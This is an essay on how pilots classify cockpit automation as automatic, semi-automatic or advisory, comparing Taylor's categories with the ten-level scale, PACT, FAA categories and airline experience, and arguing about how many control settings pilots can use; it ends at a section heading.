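# How pilots classify automation (automatic, semi-automatic or advisory) and the case for simple control structures

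## The three categories and the claim made about them

Aircraft automation is equipment that does part of a pilot's work, such as holding a height, following a route, warning of high ground or releasing decoys against a missile. Much of it can work in more than one way. For example, a flight computer that finds a better route can show it on a map, offer to fly it, or fly it without asking. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call these differences levels of automation. The levels form a scale of how deciding and acting are divided between human and machine. Somebody has to choose the level for each task. The control structure consists of the settings a pilot uses to do this and the rules for changing them.

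In 2002 Robert Taylor, a human factors scientist at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), wrote that pilots tend to see computer autonomy as automatic, semi-automatic or advisory, and that the structure for controlling it should therefore be cognitively simple. He credited the observation to "HF [human factors] research" but cited no study alongside it.

So readers have no experiment, survey or sample of pilots against which to check the claim. It may still be right, since Taylor had worked on computer aids for pilots since at least 1989 and may have been summarizing years of conversation with aircrew. But it needs outside support before anyone builds on it, and people outside aviation now have reason to want to. People hand work to machines through delegation interfaces, which let them assign tasks to automation and set its limits. An autopilot panel is a delegation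 interface, and so are the permission settings of an AI agent that writes and runs code. The designers of those settings also have to decide how many to offer.

### One storm, four arrangements

Taylor defines the three categories fairly exactly. An automatic system acts without needing the pilot's permission, "with or without" status feedback on what it did. A semi-automatic system tells the pilot what it will do and needs permission to do it. An advisory system only provides information, and the pilot acts. Manual operation, where the human does the task without the system's help, is a useful baseline for comparing the three, although it isn't a kind of computer autonomy.

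Suppose an aircraft's autopilot is following a planned route, and a line of thunderstorms lies across it. Re-routing to avoid threats and weather was one of the tasks that Taylor, Brown and Dickson studied for the Cognitive Cockpit, a Ministry of Defence project on computer assistance for fast-jet pilots (*From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, 2002).

In the manual case, the pilot sees the storm on the weather radar, works out a way round it, enters the new route and has the aircraft fly it. The computer does not suggest a route or give feedback. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft continues into the storm.

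With an advisory system, the computer works out a route to the north and displays it, perhaps with a note that it adds six minutes. The pilot decides whether to use the route and, if so, enters it, because the computer won't. As before, if the pilot does nothing, the aircraft keeps to the old route.

The semi-automatic version starts with the same display, but the computer also offers to fly the northern route if the pilot presses a button. The pilot makes the decision and the computer carries it out. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft still stays on the old route. The button saves the pilot the work of entering the new route, which helps in a busy cockpit, but it is also easy to press without reading the text above it.

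In the automatic case, the computer chooses the northern route and turns the aircraft. If the system provides status feedback, the pilot receives a message describing the change and the reason for it; otherwise, the pilot has to notice the turn. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft avoids the storm on a route that nobody on board has examined.

Taylor wrote the difference between the two versions of automatic into his definition but treated it as a variation within one category. This is odd, because the difference can affect whether the pilot knows what the aircraft is doing. Reading the message lets a pilot correct their mental model, the working picture a user has of what a system does and will do next. Without a message, the pilot may keep believing that the aircraft is following the old plan. This can easily lead to mode confusion, in which the user believes the system is in one mode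 when it is in another.

### The ten-level scale

Researchers had drawn finer distinctions long before 2002. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents a revised version with ten levels, and Taylor's categories correspond to most of them.

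| Level | What the computer does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | Manual |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Semi-automatic |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to stop the action, then acts | No clear place |
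| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Automatic |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Automatic |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides | Automatic |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Automatic |

The scale and the three categories serve different purposes. Parasuraman and colleagues offer their model to help designers decide which functions to automate and to what extent, which doesn't require pilots to keep ten levels in mind. So the ten levels don't refute Taylor, and the scale could still be sound if pilots do speak of three categories.

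The three categories omit distinctions that the longer scale makes. Levels 2 to 4 all count as advisory, but they differ in how far the computer narrows the options before the pilot sees them. At level 2 the storm display shows every workable route, at level 3 perhaps three of them, and at level 4 only the northern one, so a pilot at level 4 may never learn that a southern route was shorter. Levels 7 to 10 all count as automatic, though they differ mainly in what the pilot learns afterwards, and level 10 also shuts the human out altogether.

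Taylor's categories also fit the ten-level scale loosely at its lowest levels. His advisory category is about providing information, which a computer could do without proposing a route. A warning that a storm lies 80 miles ahead is advisory in his sense, but it has no obvious place on the scale, because level 1 allows no help and level 2 already involves options for action. This is a small problem, since a designer can widen the advisory category to include warnings without confusing anybody.

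### Level 6 and the meaning of silence

Level 6 is harder to classify. In the storm example, the computer displays the northern route with a message that it will turn in thirty seconds unless the pilot cancels. This meets only half of Taylor's definition of semi-automatic, because the computer tells the pilot what it will do but doesn't ask permission. It resembles automatic control in that the computer will act without the pilot's approval, but a pilot who has thirty seconds to cancel the turn is in a very different position from one who learns of it only when the aircraft starts to bank.

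Under an approval rule, which the research literature calls management by consent, the system acts only if the human says yes. Level 5 is the standard case. Under a veto rule, called management by exception, the system acts unless the human says no in time. Level 6 is the standard case. The display can be identical under both rules, including the map and the wording of the proposal. The rules differ only in what the system does if the human doesn't respond.

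The difference between the approval rule and the veto rule matters most when the pilot is too busy to respond. During a long exchange with air traffic control, a pilot may fail to approve a good route under the first rule or fail to object to a bad one under the second. Which mistake is worse depends on the task. Missing a good route could mean flying into a thunderstorm, while following a bad one could mean turning towards another aircraft or a missile battery that is missing from the computer's data.

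How much control a veto gives the pilot also depends on how long the pilot has to use it. Thirty seconds is plenty for a pilot in quiet cruise who is already looking at the map, but three seconds is too short for anyone to read the proposal, compare it with the fuel and the traffic, and find the button. With a window that short, the system is automatic in practice. Level 6 therefore covers a range of arrangements, and a pilot can't tell from the label alone how much control they have.

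Taylor and colleagues give one reason to let a system take silence for consent, which is that the pilot may be unable to respond properly. High acceleration can cause a loss of consciousness, and spatial disorientation gives the pilot a false sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. Taylor and colleagues distinguish disoriented pilots who don't know it, those who know and are trying to cope, and those who know but can't overcome it. For the unaware pilot, they propose alerts and advice on flight control, with the ground-collision system ready to act on the pilot's authority. For the overwhelmed pilot, they propose that flight control recovery, ground-collision avoidance, mission re-planning and defensive aids act unless the pilot revokes the action. A system that needed approval first couldn't help an unconscious pilot.

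In that proposal, the level of automation changes in flight. Researchers call automation adaptable if the human changes the level and adaptive if the system does. This design is adaptive because sensors on the pilot and the aircraft trigger the change, but only within limits the pilot agreed to beforehand. Taylor and colleagues support the design with analysis and a walkthrough of a mission storyboard, which illustrate the case for a veto rule but do not measure how well one works. They also report that operators had accepted similar earlier ideas only with reservations, and that the need to override the pilot's authority had "proved hard to sell".

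Taylor's other work suggests that he might have classed level 6 as semi-automatic. He helped to devise PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), a British scheme of three modes and six levels, which places "advised action unless revoked" in a middle mode that the 2002 paper describes as semi-automatic. This evidence is inconclusive, because the middle mode also includes purely advisory levels and is therefore much wider than the semi-automatic category in his sentence about pilots. Finding out whether pilots regard a veto rule as a kind of request or a kind of action would require asking them.

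### Three claims in one sentence

Taylor's sentence starts with how pilots see autonomy and ends with how engineers should build its controls. A cognitively simple control structure here means one with few settings, which are easy to tell apart and whose effects the user can predict under load. Getting from the first half of the sentence to the second requires three claims: that pilots think in few categories, that they prefer few settings, and that they perform better with few settings. Any of these could be true while the other two are false.

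Testing the claim about how pilots think requires evidence of how they classify systems. A researcher might write twenty short descriptions of system behaviour, covering all ten levels, and ask pilots to sort them into as many piles as they like. If most pilots made three piles matching Taylor's categories, that would be decent support for the claim. It would also be interesting to see where they put the level 6 descriptions. Interviews can help too, but asking whether a system is "automatic or advisory" gives pilots the categories in advance. Even a clear result would have limits, because people often talk in broad terms about things they can distinguish finely when they need to.

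Pilots show their preferences by what they choose, ideally after they have used the alternatives. The guarded acceptance that Taylor and colleagues report is evidence about whether operators wanted a particular function, not about whether they would prefer three settings for it or six.

Testing performance requires a comparison in which the automation and the tasks stay the same while the number of settings varies. Measures could include the time taken to choose a setting, the number of wrong choices, and how the mission went. The load on the pilots must also be realistic, because a test in a quiet simulator could miss a real difference between control structures. Taylor and J. Reising describe a parallel result from display design in *Collaborative Crew Performance in Complex Operational Systems* (1998), the proceedings of a symposium of NATO's Research and Technology Organization. Steiner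 gave pilots information about aircraft systems as either text or icons. The pilots did equally well with both on very simple displays, and did better with icons only as the displays grew more complex.

Steiner's pilots also said that the icons were easier to interpret, so in that case opinion and measured performance agreed. The two can differ, since a pilot might like having ten finely graded settings but still pick the wrong one when a missile is approaching.

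The same 1998 paper seems to contain the step missing from Taylor's argument. Its first guideline for cockpit design is to conform to the pilot's mental model, because the closer a display comes to that model, the more it helps. If pilots picture a fuel valve as a lever that lies in line with the pipe when fuel is flowing, the display should draw it that way, even if the real valve is electronic and has no lever. The evidence includes a head-up display that draws the commanded flight path as a road in the sky. Pilots flew better with it than with the standard symbols in every case tested. Applying the guideline to autonomy helps explain the "therefore" in Taylor's sentence. The reasoning would be that pilots picture three categories, so a control structure with three categories will match that picture and work better.

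This is a reasonable argument, but it has two weak points. First, the supporting evidence concerns pictures of flight paths and aircraft systems, and a level of autonomy is much more abstract. Second, the guideline recommends a match, not necessarily a small number of settings. If pilots treated "I'll do it if you say yes" and "I'll do it unless you say no" as different arrangements, the matching structure would need a setting for each.

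Taylor and colleagues themselves ask for simplicity. They name a "simple, readily understandable and easily controllable" set of levels as one of two keys to keeping the pilot in authority while the computer does the work. The other is accurate monitoring of the pilot, the mission and the environment. They say only that these requirements "are believed to be" central to a trustworthy system. Their judgement deserves some weight because they had just spent three years on the problem, but it is a judgement about design and does not settle how many levels are too many.

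Fewer settings also have a drawback. If a fast-jet pilot has only the three categories, strictly defined, the veto rule is no longer available. To release decoys, the pilot must then either answer a question in the middle of a missile attack or let the computer use up the supply without notice.

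## Theory: how many levels a person can use

Adding a fourth setting for the veto rule would solve the decoy problem. But if missile attacks justify an extra setting, bad weather may justify another, and a designer who keeps adding them will end up with something close to the ten-level scale. To decide where to stop, the designer needs to know how much harder each extra setting makes the system to use. The published scales offer little help, because most were built for other purposes.

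### Why the scales differ in length

Attempts to divide work between people and machines go back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared what each does better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2017), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, trace levels of automation to the same work. A list of strengths tends to give each job wholly to one side, whereas levels describe jobs that the two share. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their 1978 scale to counter the popular notion that systems were either automated or not, and never intended it to guide design. Its ten levels suit the original purpose well, since each level between the extremes is an example of a partly automated system.

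*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report on airliners, describes a continuum of control and management with seven stops. The first is direct manual control. The second is assisted control, with aids such as a flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer. In shared control, the basic mode of the Airbus A320, computers shape the pilot's inputs and keep the aircraft within limits. Under management by delegation, the pilot tells the autopilot what to do, for example to hold a heading or follow a path. The last three stops are the approval rule, the veto rule and autonomous operation. Billings illustrates the stops with equipment already flying. The A320, for instance, wouldn't start a programmed descent from cruise until the pilot enabled it, which was the first approval rule he knew of in an aircraft.

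In shared control, the human and the machine act on the same controls at the same time. It fits none of Taylor's three categories, because in each category only one of the two acts.

Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of what is happening around them, uses five steps in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*: fully manual, implementation aiding, decision aiding, supervisory control and full autonomy. Her scale puts help with carrying out a task before help with deciding, whereas Taylor's categories start with advice and put action by the machine later. Both orders make sense, because it is hard to say whether an autopilot that only holds the heading the pilot selects is more or less automated than a route planner that chooses a route but has no link to the autopilot.

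The 2000 model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens avoids the problem by setting a separate level for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the storm example, the radar might collect weather data by itself, the computer might predict where the storm will be in twenty minutes, and the autopilot might fly a route that the pilot chose alone. Such a system is highly automated at every stage except deciding, so a single level would misdescribe it. An engineer comparing two designs needs this detail. But even with three steps at each stage, one task has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible profiles, which is too many for a cockpit switch.

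A scale that describes a system doesn't necessarily work as a control for its user. A familiar example is the six SAE levels for cars, which run from Level 0 (fully manual) to Level 5 (fully automated). *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022), a conference paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that Level 1 covers automatic control of either speed or steering and Level 2 covers both. The standard describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". As Jamieson and Skraaning point out, the levels exclude automatic emergency braking, so a driver can't tell from a car's level whether it will brake for a pedestrian.

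*Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* distinguishes a "who does what" view of automation from a "how to work together" view. Most scales take the first view, but a pilot reaching for a control also needs to know how to work with the machine, including what it will do if the pilot does nothing.

### The argument for few settings

A person has to remember each setting, tell it from its neighbours, choose it in time and recognize it when it is active. If every extra setting makes these things harder, a structure with fewer settings will be easier to use, whether or not pilots picture three categories of automation.

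The premise about memory is the easiest to accept. Billings argues that a wider range of options requires more training time, and that pilots need further time to stay familiar with the whole range. This burden is probably greatest for settings that pilots seldom use. A pilot who selects a level twice a year may remember that it exists but forget whether it needs the pilot's approval before acting.

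How easily a person can tell settings apart depends on how clearly they differ, as well as how many there are. The FAA has proposed three categories for urban air mobility, meaning short flights over cities in new kinds of aircraft. A human "within the loop" always controls the systems directly. A human "on the loop" supervises and can take full control at will. A human "over the loop" monitors passively until the automation prompts them to act. Kaliardos asks whether a human over the loop may step in at will or must wait for the prompt, and the definitions don't make this clear. Ordinary cockpit alerts could belong to all three categories. Six settings with plain labels and visibly different effects might well be easier to tell apart than these three.

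Time pressure matters only for settings that pilots change in flight. If the crew chooses the level for each task at the briefing, as the Cognitive Cockpit team partly envisaged, they can take ten minutes to decide. In the air, people seem to fall back on whatever is quick. Billings observes that reprogramming a flight management computer can be so cumbersome that pilots often find it easier to revert to a lower level of automation, even though they may lose some of the full system's protection. This supports the premise, although the difficulty comes from entering the instructions as well as from the number of options.

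The last premise concerns knowing which setting is active. The danger is mode confusion, and more settings give a pilot more ways to be wrong. Displaying the active setting prominently can reduce this danger, but it helps less when the setting changes by itself, as in adaptive automation, because the pilot has no action of their own to remember.

The premises make a decent case that extra settings have drawbacks, but they don't establish how many settings are best. The same reasoning favours two settings over three and one over two, so at some point the benefits of having a choice must outweigh those drawbacks.

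### Counting the configurations

The drawbacks of having more levels look much larger when a pilot shares several tasks with the machine. Suppose the pilot can set the level separately for five tasks, such as route planning, defensive aids, terrain avoidance, fuel and radio. With six levels, there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 possible configurations. Halving the number of levels to three cuts the total by a factor of 32, to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

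The number of tasks matters just as much. Three levels and eight tasks give 6,561 configurations, nearly as many as in the original design. Merging the original five tasks into two, with six levels each, gives only 36. A designer who wants fewer configurations might therefore do better to combine tasks than to remove levels.

The total number of configurations affects the people who test the aircraft more than it affects pilots. At ten minutes per configuration, a team would need 1,296 hours to try all 7,776 and about 40 hours to try 243. A pilot uses five controls with six positions each and has to learn only six meanings, as long as the positions mean the same thing on every control.

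When tasks affect each other, settings that are sensible separately can be dangerous together. Suppose route planning is automatic and defensive aids are semi-automatic. The computer may turn the aircraft away from a storm and into missile range without the pilot's approval, then wait for approval to release decoys. Five tasks make ten pairs, so there are 360 pairs of settings to check with six levels of automation and 90 with three. Most will be harmless, but someone has to find the dangerous ones before pilots encounter them in flight.

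Kaliardos does a similar count for cars. He starts with three driving functions: controlling speed, steering, and detecting and responding to objects. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode, which makes six. Adding the job of checking whether conditions suit each function makes twelve, and separating decisions from actions makes 24. If either the human or the machine could do each of these, there would be about 16.8 million ways to share the driving. Many would be absurd, but the SAE levels are still a handful of combinations chosen from a very large number, and Kaliardos finds the rationale for the choice unclear.

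### Defaults, groups and missing settings

A designer can hide most of these configurations from the pilot. The simplest way is to give every task a default level, so that the pilot only has to remember the exceptions. Another is to group settings into a few named bundles, perhaps for transit, approach, attack and emergency. If there are four bundles and the pilot may change one task in each, six levels give at most 104 configurations, fewer than the 243 that three levels give when the pilot sets every task freely. So a system with six levels can be simpler to manage than one with three, depending on how the designer arranges the levels.

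A pilot who selects the "attack" bundle changes five settings with one press but still needs to know what all five now are. If the pilot forgets that the radio has also gone automatic, the bundle has hidden the complexity without removing it. Bundling also requires the designer to guess which settings belong together. Billings notes that pilots often mix levels, for example by controlling thrust by hand while the autopilot flies the path. Pilots also differ in how they think and how recently they have flown, and a pilot's fatigue can vary from day to day. Billings concludes that designers must provide a reasonable range of options, but he leaves open whether they should narrow the range that pilots already had.

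If the settings are too coarse, pilots have to use the second-best one, as with the decoys. Whether this matters more than the confusion caused by extra settings depends on how often each problem occurs and how much harm it does. Suppose a veto rule would be the best setting in 20 out of 100 missile attacks, and adding it would lead pilots to pick a wrong setting 10 more times. If the two failures are equally bad, the veto rule is worth adding. If picking a wrong setting is three times as bad as using the second-best one, the extra errors count for 30 against 20, and the pilots are better off without the rule. These figures are invented, but a designer would need real ones to defend any particular number of levels, and they would probably differ between decoys and fuel.

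### The dispute over levels

Some researchers doubt the assumption made so far, that levels are a sensible way to think about automation, and part of their evidence is experimental. Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a 2014 review in which Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies of how the degree of automation affects people's performance. Only four of the studies used participants other than students. Two of those tested military personnel, one tested air traffic controllers and one tested airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning added a simulator study with licensed nuclear plant operators.

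Routine performance on the main task had no correlation with the degree of automation in three of the five studies, a perfect positive correlation in one, and a strong negative correlation in the other. If levels predict performance, the studies should show some common pattern as the machine does more. A designer couldn't use results this scattered to pick a level for a cockpit. However, five studies can't show that the level makes no difference, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method they borrowed from the review.

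These experiments varied how much the machine did, not how many settings the operator had to choose from, so they provide little evidence for or against Taylor's conclusion about simple control structures.

The experience of airlines is more directly relevant. In a 2013 report for an FAA working group, which Jamieson and Skraaning quote at length, Abbott, McKenney and Railsback describe airlines that first gave their pilots a simple ladder of levels to follow. After using it in training and operations, several concluded that it "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots select the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle independently and in different combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

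Working pilots did use this simple scheme, and the airlines gave it up. The ladder seems to have failed because it put the whole flight deck on a single scale, and a ladder with only three steps would have the same fault. Three settings for each task might work, since the pilot could still combine them freely. The airlines' experience should discourage anyone who takes Taylor's sentence as a reason to put one three-way switch in the cockpit.

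Kaliardos accepts that categories can help to structure research and objects mainly to using them to set requirements. When the FAA approves an aircraft design, its specialists may examine hundreds of functions in detail, and they don't use automation categories because these hide what they need to see. He worries that an advisory committee on drones flown beyond the operator's sight appeared to recommend that the level of automation should determine what qualifications the pilot needs. Two drones at the same level could place quite different demands on their pilots.

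Engineers outside aviation have complained about levels of automation too. Jamieson and Skraaning recount a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at Schlumberger, said his technical section had spent five or six meetings on them. He asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. This was only one workshop, but the people there had real machines to automate and a reason to want the idea to work.

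David Kaber, an industrial engineer who helped develop one of the best-known sets of levels, has defended the use of levels. His paper opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, and according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, it addressed criticisms such as the claim that designers should not use some levels at all. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber admits that the experiments conflict. He still thinks levels are useful, and that researchers shouldn't discard the best tool they can offer designers until they have a replacement. He wants finer levels, backed by descriptions of how people respond to each one. In Kaber (2019), *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, he gives the example of his own attempt to specify the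 SAE levels further. Endsley also keeps levels, as one of several choices in designing automation, alongside which functions to automate and when. In her scheme, the level for a given task can change over time as needed.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply to Kaber that more detail won't fix a faulty concept, and that researchers have had 65 years to make this one work. They are right that the lack of an alternative doesn't make a poor predictor better. But predicting performance is only one use for levels. A designer may want words to distinguish a system that asks for approval before acting from one that doesn't, even if neither reliably produces better flying.

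Kaber's remedy would give designers more levels, while Taylor wanted pilots to have fewer. Both are possible if the pilot can predict what the few settings will do.

### How regulators divide automation

Regulators still use levels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a set in its artificial intelligence roadmap, and the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of regulatory experts from 63 countries, has another for drones. The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper on the law of England and Wales, discusses both as frameworks for describing levels of autonomy. Regulators need such descriptions to decide what to require of manufacturers and crews.

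The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) cites the EASA and JARUS schemes and proposes four categories of its own, based largely on what the pilot still has to do.

| Category | What the automation does | What is left to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps with the task | Performing the task |
| Supervised | Performs the task under supervision | Monitoring it, and correcting it or taking over when necessary |
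| Alternative | Performs the task without supervision, though perhaps not in all conditions | Performing the task when conditions are outside its range |
| Autonomous | Performs the task without supervision in all conditions | Nothing, because the pilot has no means of performing the task |

The FAA applies these categories to tasks and considers the term "autonomous aircraft" too broad for setting requirements. The Law Commission uses the term for an aircraft that has no human pilot or whose pilot can't intervene in normal operation. The FAA's approach fits the airlines' experience better, because one aircraft can have supervised steering and assistive fuel planning at the same time.

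Taylor and the FAA classify automation by different criteria. Taylor's advisory systems are mostly assistive in the FAA's terms. But if an autopilot turns to avoid a storm and the pilot must monitor the turn, the FAA's category is supervised, whether or not the autopilot asked permission first. The FAA's categories don't depend on who gives permission. Taylor's automatic category includes supervised, alternative and autonomous systems, so a pilot can't use it to determine whether a system needs watching. For a pilot with five tasks running at once, that may be the most useful thing to know about each of them.

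The FAA's advice on simplicity is close to Taylor's conclusion. It urges designers to reduce the variety of modes, settings and combinations that pilots must manage, provided the simplicity doesn't hide the underlying complexity and pilots can predict what the system will do. The FAA bases this guiding principle on decades of experience with transport aircraft and cites no experiment comparing different numbers of settings.

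The FAA suggests that designers might combine automated tasks into a few high-level ones, or make the control of some tasks autonomous. Making a task autonomous simplifies it the most, since the pilot then has no setting to remember or confuse. But the FAA also notes that pilots have traditionally handled situations the designer didn't foresee, and that they can't easily do so once a task is autonomous. If a terrain-avoidance system has no settings and its map is missing a new radio mast, the pilot may see the mast and have no way to steer around it.

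## What aircraft design programmes learned from pilots

Taylor had spent more than a decade among people who built computer assistants for fighter pilots when he wrote that pilots see autonomy as automatic, semi-automatic or advisory. Their programmes brought engineers and aircrew together, and someone had to decide what the computer could do without the pilot's approval. If human factors research did find that pilots think in these three categories, the finding most likely came from these programmes.

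### The electronic crewmember

Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, trace public interest in an electronic assistant for pilots to *Star Wars*, in which a pilot flies into battle with a robot on board. A real robot would be too heavy for a combat aircraft, so engineers set out to put its intelligence into the aircraft's computers. They called the result an "electronic crewmember" or a "black box back seater". In 1985, the United States began a major programme to build one, the Pilot's Associate. Some of its results went into the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for helicopters. France, Britain and Germany had their own programmes.

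An electronic crewmember can do many more kinds of work than an autopilot. It might monitor fuel, plan a route, warn of a missile and release decoys, and the pilot might want a different arrangement with it for each task. According to Taylor, the designers of the Pilot's Associate distinguished seven operational relationships between pilot and computer, then grouped them into a few modes that the pilot could select. Taylor says there were four modes but lists five.

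This is an early example of the policy Taylor recommends, which gives engineers fine distinctions and pilots coarse ones. It suggests that the designers thought pilots needed few modes. It doesn't show that pilots already had those modes in mind, and the counts of four and five don't match the three categories of automatic, semi-automatic and advisory. For a review of the programme, Taylor cites a paper he wrote with Reising for the 1998 NATO RTO symposium, so the citation isn't independent support.

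The programme also had a rule that controlling the aid must take the pilot less effort than the aid saves. Suppose a route planner saves the pilot 20 seconds of work with the map. If the pilot needs 8 seconds to read the suggestion and another 15 to find and set the right level of automation, using the aid takes 3 seconds longer than doing the work by hand. The pilot would do better without the aid, and would probably leave it off in a busy cockpit.

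The rule is a good reason to keep controls simple, regardless of how pilots classify automation. But it limits total effort, not the number of settings. If the pilot chooses the level before take-off, they don't spend the 15 seconds in flight, whether there are three levels or six. A three-way switch that the pilot has to reset every few minutes could easily break the rule.

### What aircrew asked for

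In April 1987, US Air Force representatives gave a paper in London and again in Swansea on how a pilot and a computer, or "electronic crewmember", might share the work. Both audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, whether the two were really a team, and why a pilot was needed at all. Further talks among American, British and German specialists led to a workshop in 1988, another in 1990 and a third at Cambridge in September 1994, with Taylor and Reising as chairmen.

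The Cambridge meeting was limited to 60 invited people. After 27 papers, six groups of aircrew, cockpit designers and artificial intelligence specialists discussed what the technology would mean for the cockpit. According to Taylor and Reising's summary, the aircrew consistently asked designers to involve them as early as possible. They were willing to have an electronic crewmember as long as it gave them no surprises and left them in charge, and they did not want to become "tag along button pushers". They also wanted decision aids to give them information related to their own decision criteria.

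The remark about button pushers suggests a problem with the approval rule. A pilot has full authority to approve or reject a route around a storm, but has little basis for deciding if the display shows only the recommended route and not the fuel and time each alternative would take. The aircrew seem to have wanted the facts they needed to decide for themselves. A system can be classified as semi-automatic whether or not it provides those facts.

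Their other demands don't point to three categories either. "No surprises" rules out a computer that turns the aircraft without warning, but allows one that acts by itself under rules the pilot knows well. Pilots can be in charge if the computer must get their approval before acting, if they can veto its actions, or arguably if it is fully automatic but they can switch it off. So a designer could satisfy these aircrew with several different sets of levels, and using the three that Taylor names wouldn't guarantee that they would be satisfied.

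Taylor and Reising only partly agreed with the aircrew. They thought missions were becoming so complex, and crews so small, that pilots would probably need some automated help with decisions as well as the relevant facts. Group Captain G. A. Miller, who sponsored human factors research at the Ministry of Defence and described himself as an operator, agreed with the aircrew more. In his keynote address, he argued that computers couldn't match human ingenuity when something unexpected happened, so aircrew had to command and researchers should concentrate on decision support. His argument mostly supports advisory systems, though it depends on what computers could do in 1994.

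Miller also argued for listening to aircrew early, because designers tended to finish each system before considering how it would fit into the cockpit, and by then changes were expensive. The original navigation and attack system of the Jaguar, an Anglo-French strike aircraft, was so badly integrated that people thought it had contributed to several fatal accidents. The RAF waited almost ten years for a satisfactory upgrade.

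The workshop is decent evidence of what some pilots would accept. Their message agrees with the guarded acceptance that Taylor's team later reported for systems that take over from a disabled pilot. But the summary comes from the organisers, who don't say how many participants were aircrew or how many of those held each view. It also covers only what pilots wanted from a computer, not how they would classify computers, so Taylor's three categories don't appear in the aircrew's message.

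### The Cognitive Cockpit

The Cognitive Cockpit was a later British attempt at an electronic crewmember. It ran for three years at Farnborough and focused on one very demanding situation. A missile site appears without warning, and the pilot of a single-seat jet has to use decoys and plan a new route at the same time.

The system had three main parts. A situation assessor monitored the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions. A cognition monitor estimated how well the pilot was coping from measures such as brain activity, heart rate, gaze direction and use of the controls. A tasking interface manager compared their outputs with the mission plan, then determined which tasks the computer should take on and how to present information to the pilot.

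Taylor and colleagues give an example of what the combination could detect. When an aircraft is nose-down and accelerating, the forces on the inner ear can make a pilot feel that the flight path is level. A glance out of the window corrects the illusion, but a pilot who is studying a digital map may not look. The aircraft's instruments show the descent and the monitor shows the pilot looking at the map, which together suggest that the pilot hasn't noticed the descent. Neither measurement alone would be alarming, since pilots often descend on purpose and read maps.

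The team drew on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for how the pilot would instruct the computer. The pilot was to give it a task much as he would give one to another skilled crewmember, by stating a goal, a partial plan or a constraint. This only works if pilot and computer share a model of the tasks. An instruction to re-route around a threat is useless if the computer's model doesn't include the need to keep enough fuel to reach the airfield.

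A human crewmember would know roughly, from training and rank, when to go ahead and when to check with the pilot, but the computer needed explicit limits. PACT was the scheme for setting those limits.

Experts contributed to the project mainly by supplying knowledge of how to check a mission's progress, judge the health of the aircraft's systems, attack a target, and decide when to use decoys or a new route. This gave the computer a description of what a competent pilot would do. Taylor and colleagues also say they found it essential for the pilot to keep authority while handing over tasks, but they describe no study that led them to this, and they report none on how pilots classify automation.

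### The six levels of PACT

PACT has three modes, commanded, assisted and automatic. The assisted mode has four levels, which makes six levels in all. The last column of the table compares them with Taylor's categories.

| Mode and level | What the computer does | Pilot's authority | Information for the pilot | Taylor's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic (5) | Acts with full autonomy | Can interrupt | Whether it is on, warnings of failure, performance only if required | Automatic |
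| Assisted: Direct Support (4) | Advises an action and takes it unless the pilot revokes it | Can revoke the action | Feedback on the action, alerts if it fails | No clear place |
| Assisted: In Support (3) | Advises an action and takes it if the pilot authorizes it | Accepts the advice and authorizes the action | Advice beforehand, feedback afterwards, alerts if the action fails | Semi-automatic |
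| Assisted: Advisory (2) | Gives advice | Accepts the advice | Advice beforehand | Advisory |
| Assisted: At Call (1) | Gives advice if the pilot requests it | Full | Advice on request | Advisory |
| Commanded (0) | Nothing | Full | None, because the pilot sees his own performance directly | Manual |

The pilot keeps some authority at every PACT level. He can interrupt even the automatic mode, so PACT has no equivalent of the top step of the ten-level scale, where the computer ignores the human. This fits what the aircrew at Cambridge had asked for.

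The biggest change comes between levels 3 and 4, where the pilot becomes the computer's backup instead of the other way round. At level 3 the computer acts only if the pilot approves, but at level 4 it acts unless the pilot objects. The names "In Support" and "Direct Support" don't indicate this difference, and their similarity is an obvious source of mode confusion. A designer who wanted to keep all six levels could reduce the danger just by renaming these two.

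The information listed for level 4 includes feedback on the computer's action and alerts about its failure, but no advance notice, which pilots need if they are to revoke the action in time. The team evidently intended to give notice, because the level's definition uses the term "advised action" and the demonstration included warnings of what the computer was about to do. The table should still list advance notice, because a veto rule depends on it more than on anything else there.

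Taylor and colleagues named the four assisted levels after the terms armies use for kinds of support between land forces, because they wanted levels that would suit the mental models of military users. This is the closest they come to saying how pilots already think, and it fits poorly with Taylor's sentence. If military users already think of support in four grades, then four might be the natural number for the middle of the scale alone. But the terms come from soldiers, the users were fast-jet pilots, and the team reports no test of whether pilots found the terms familiar.

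### Contracts and the chaff example

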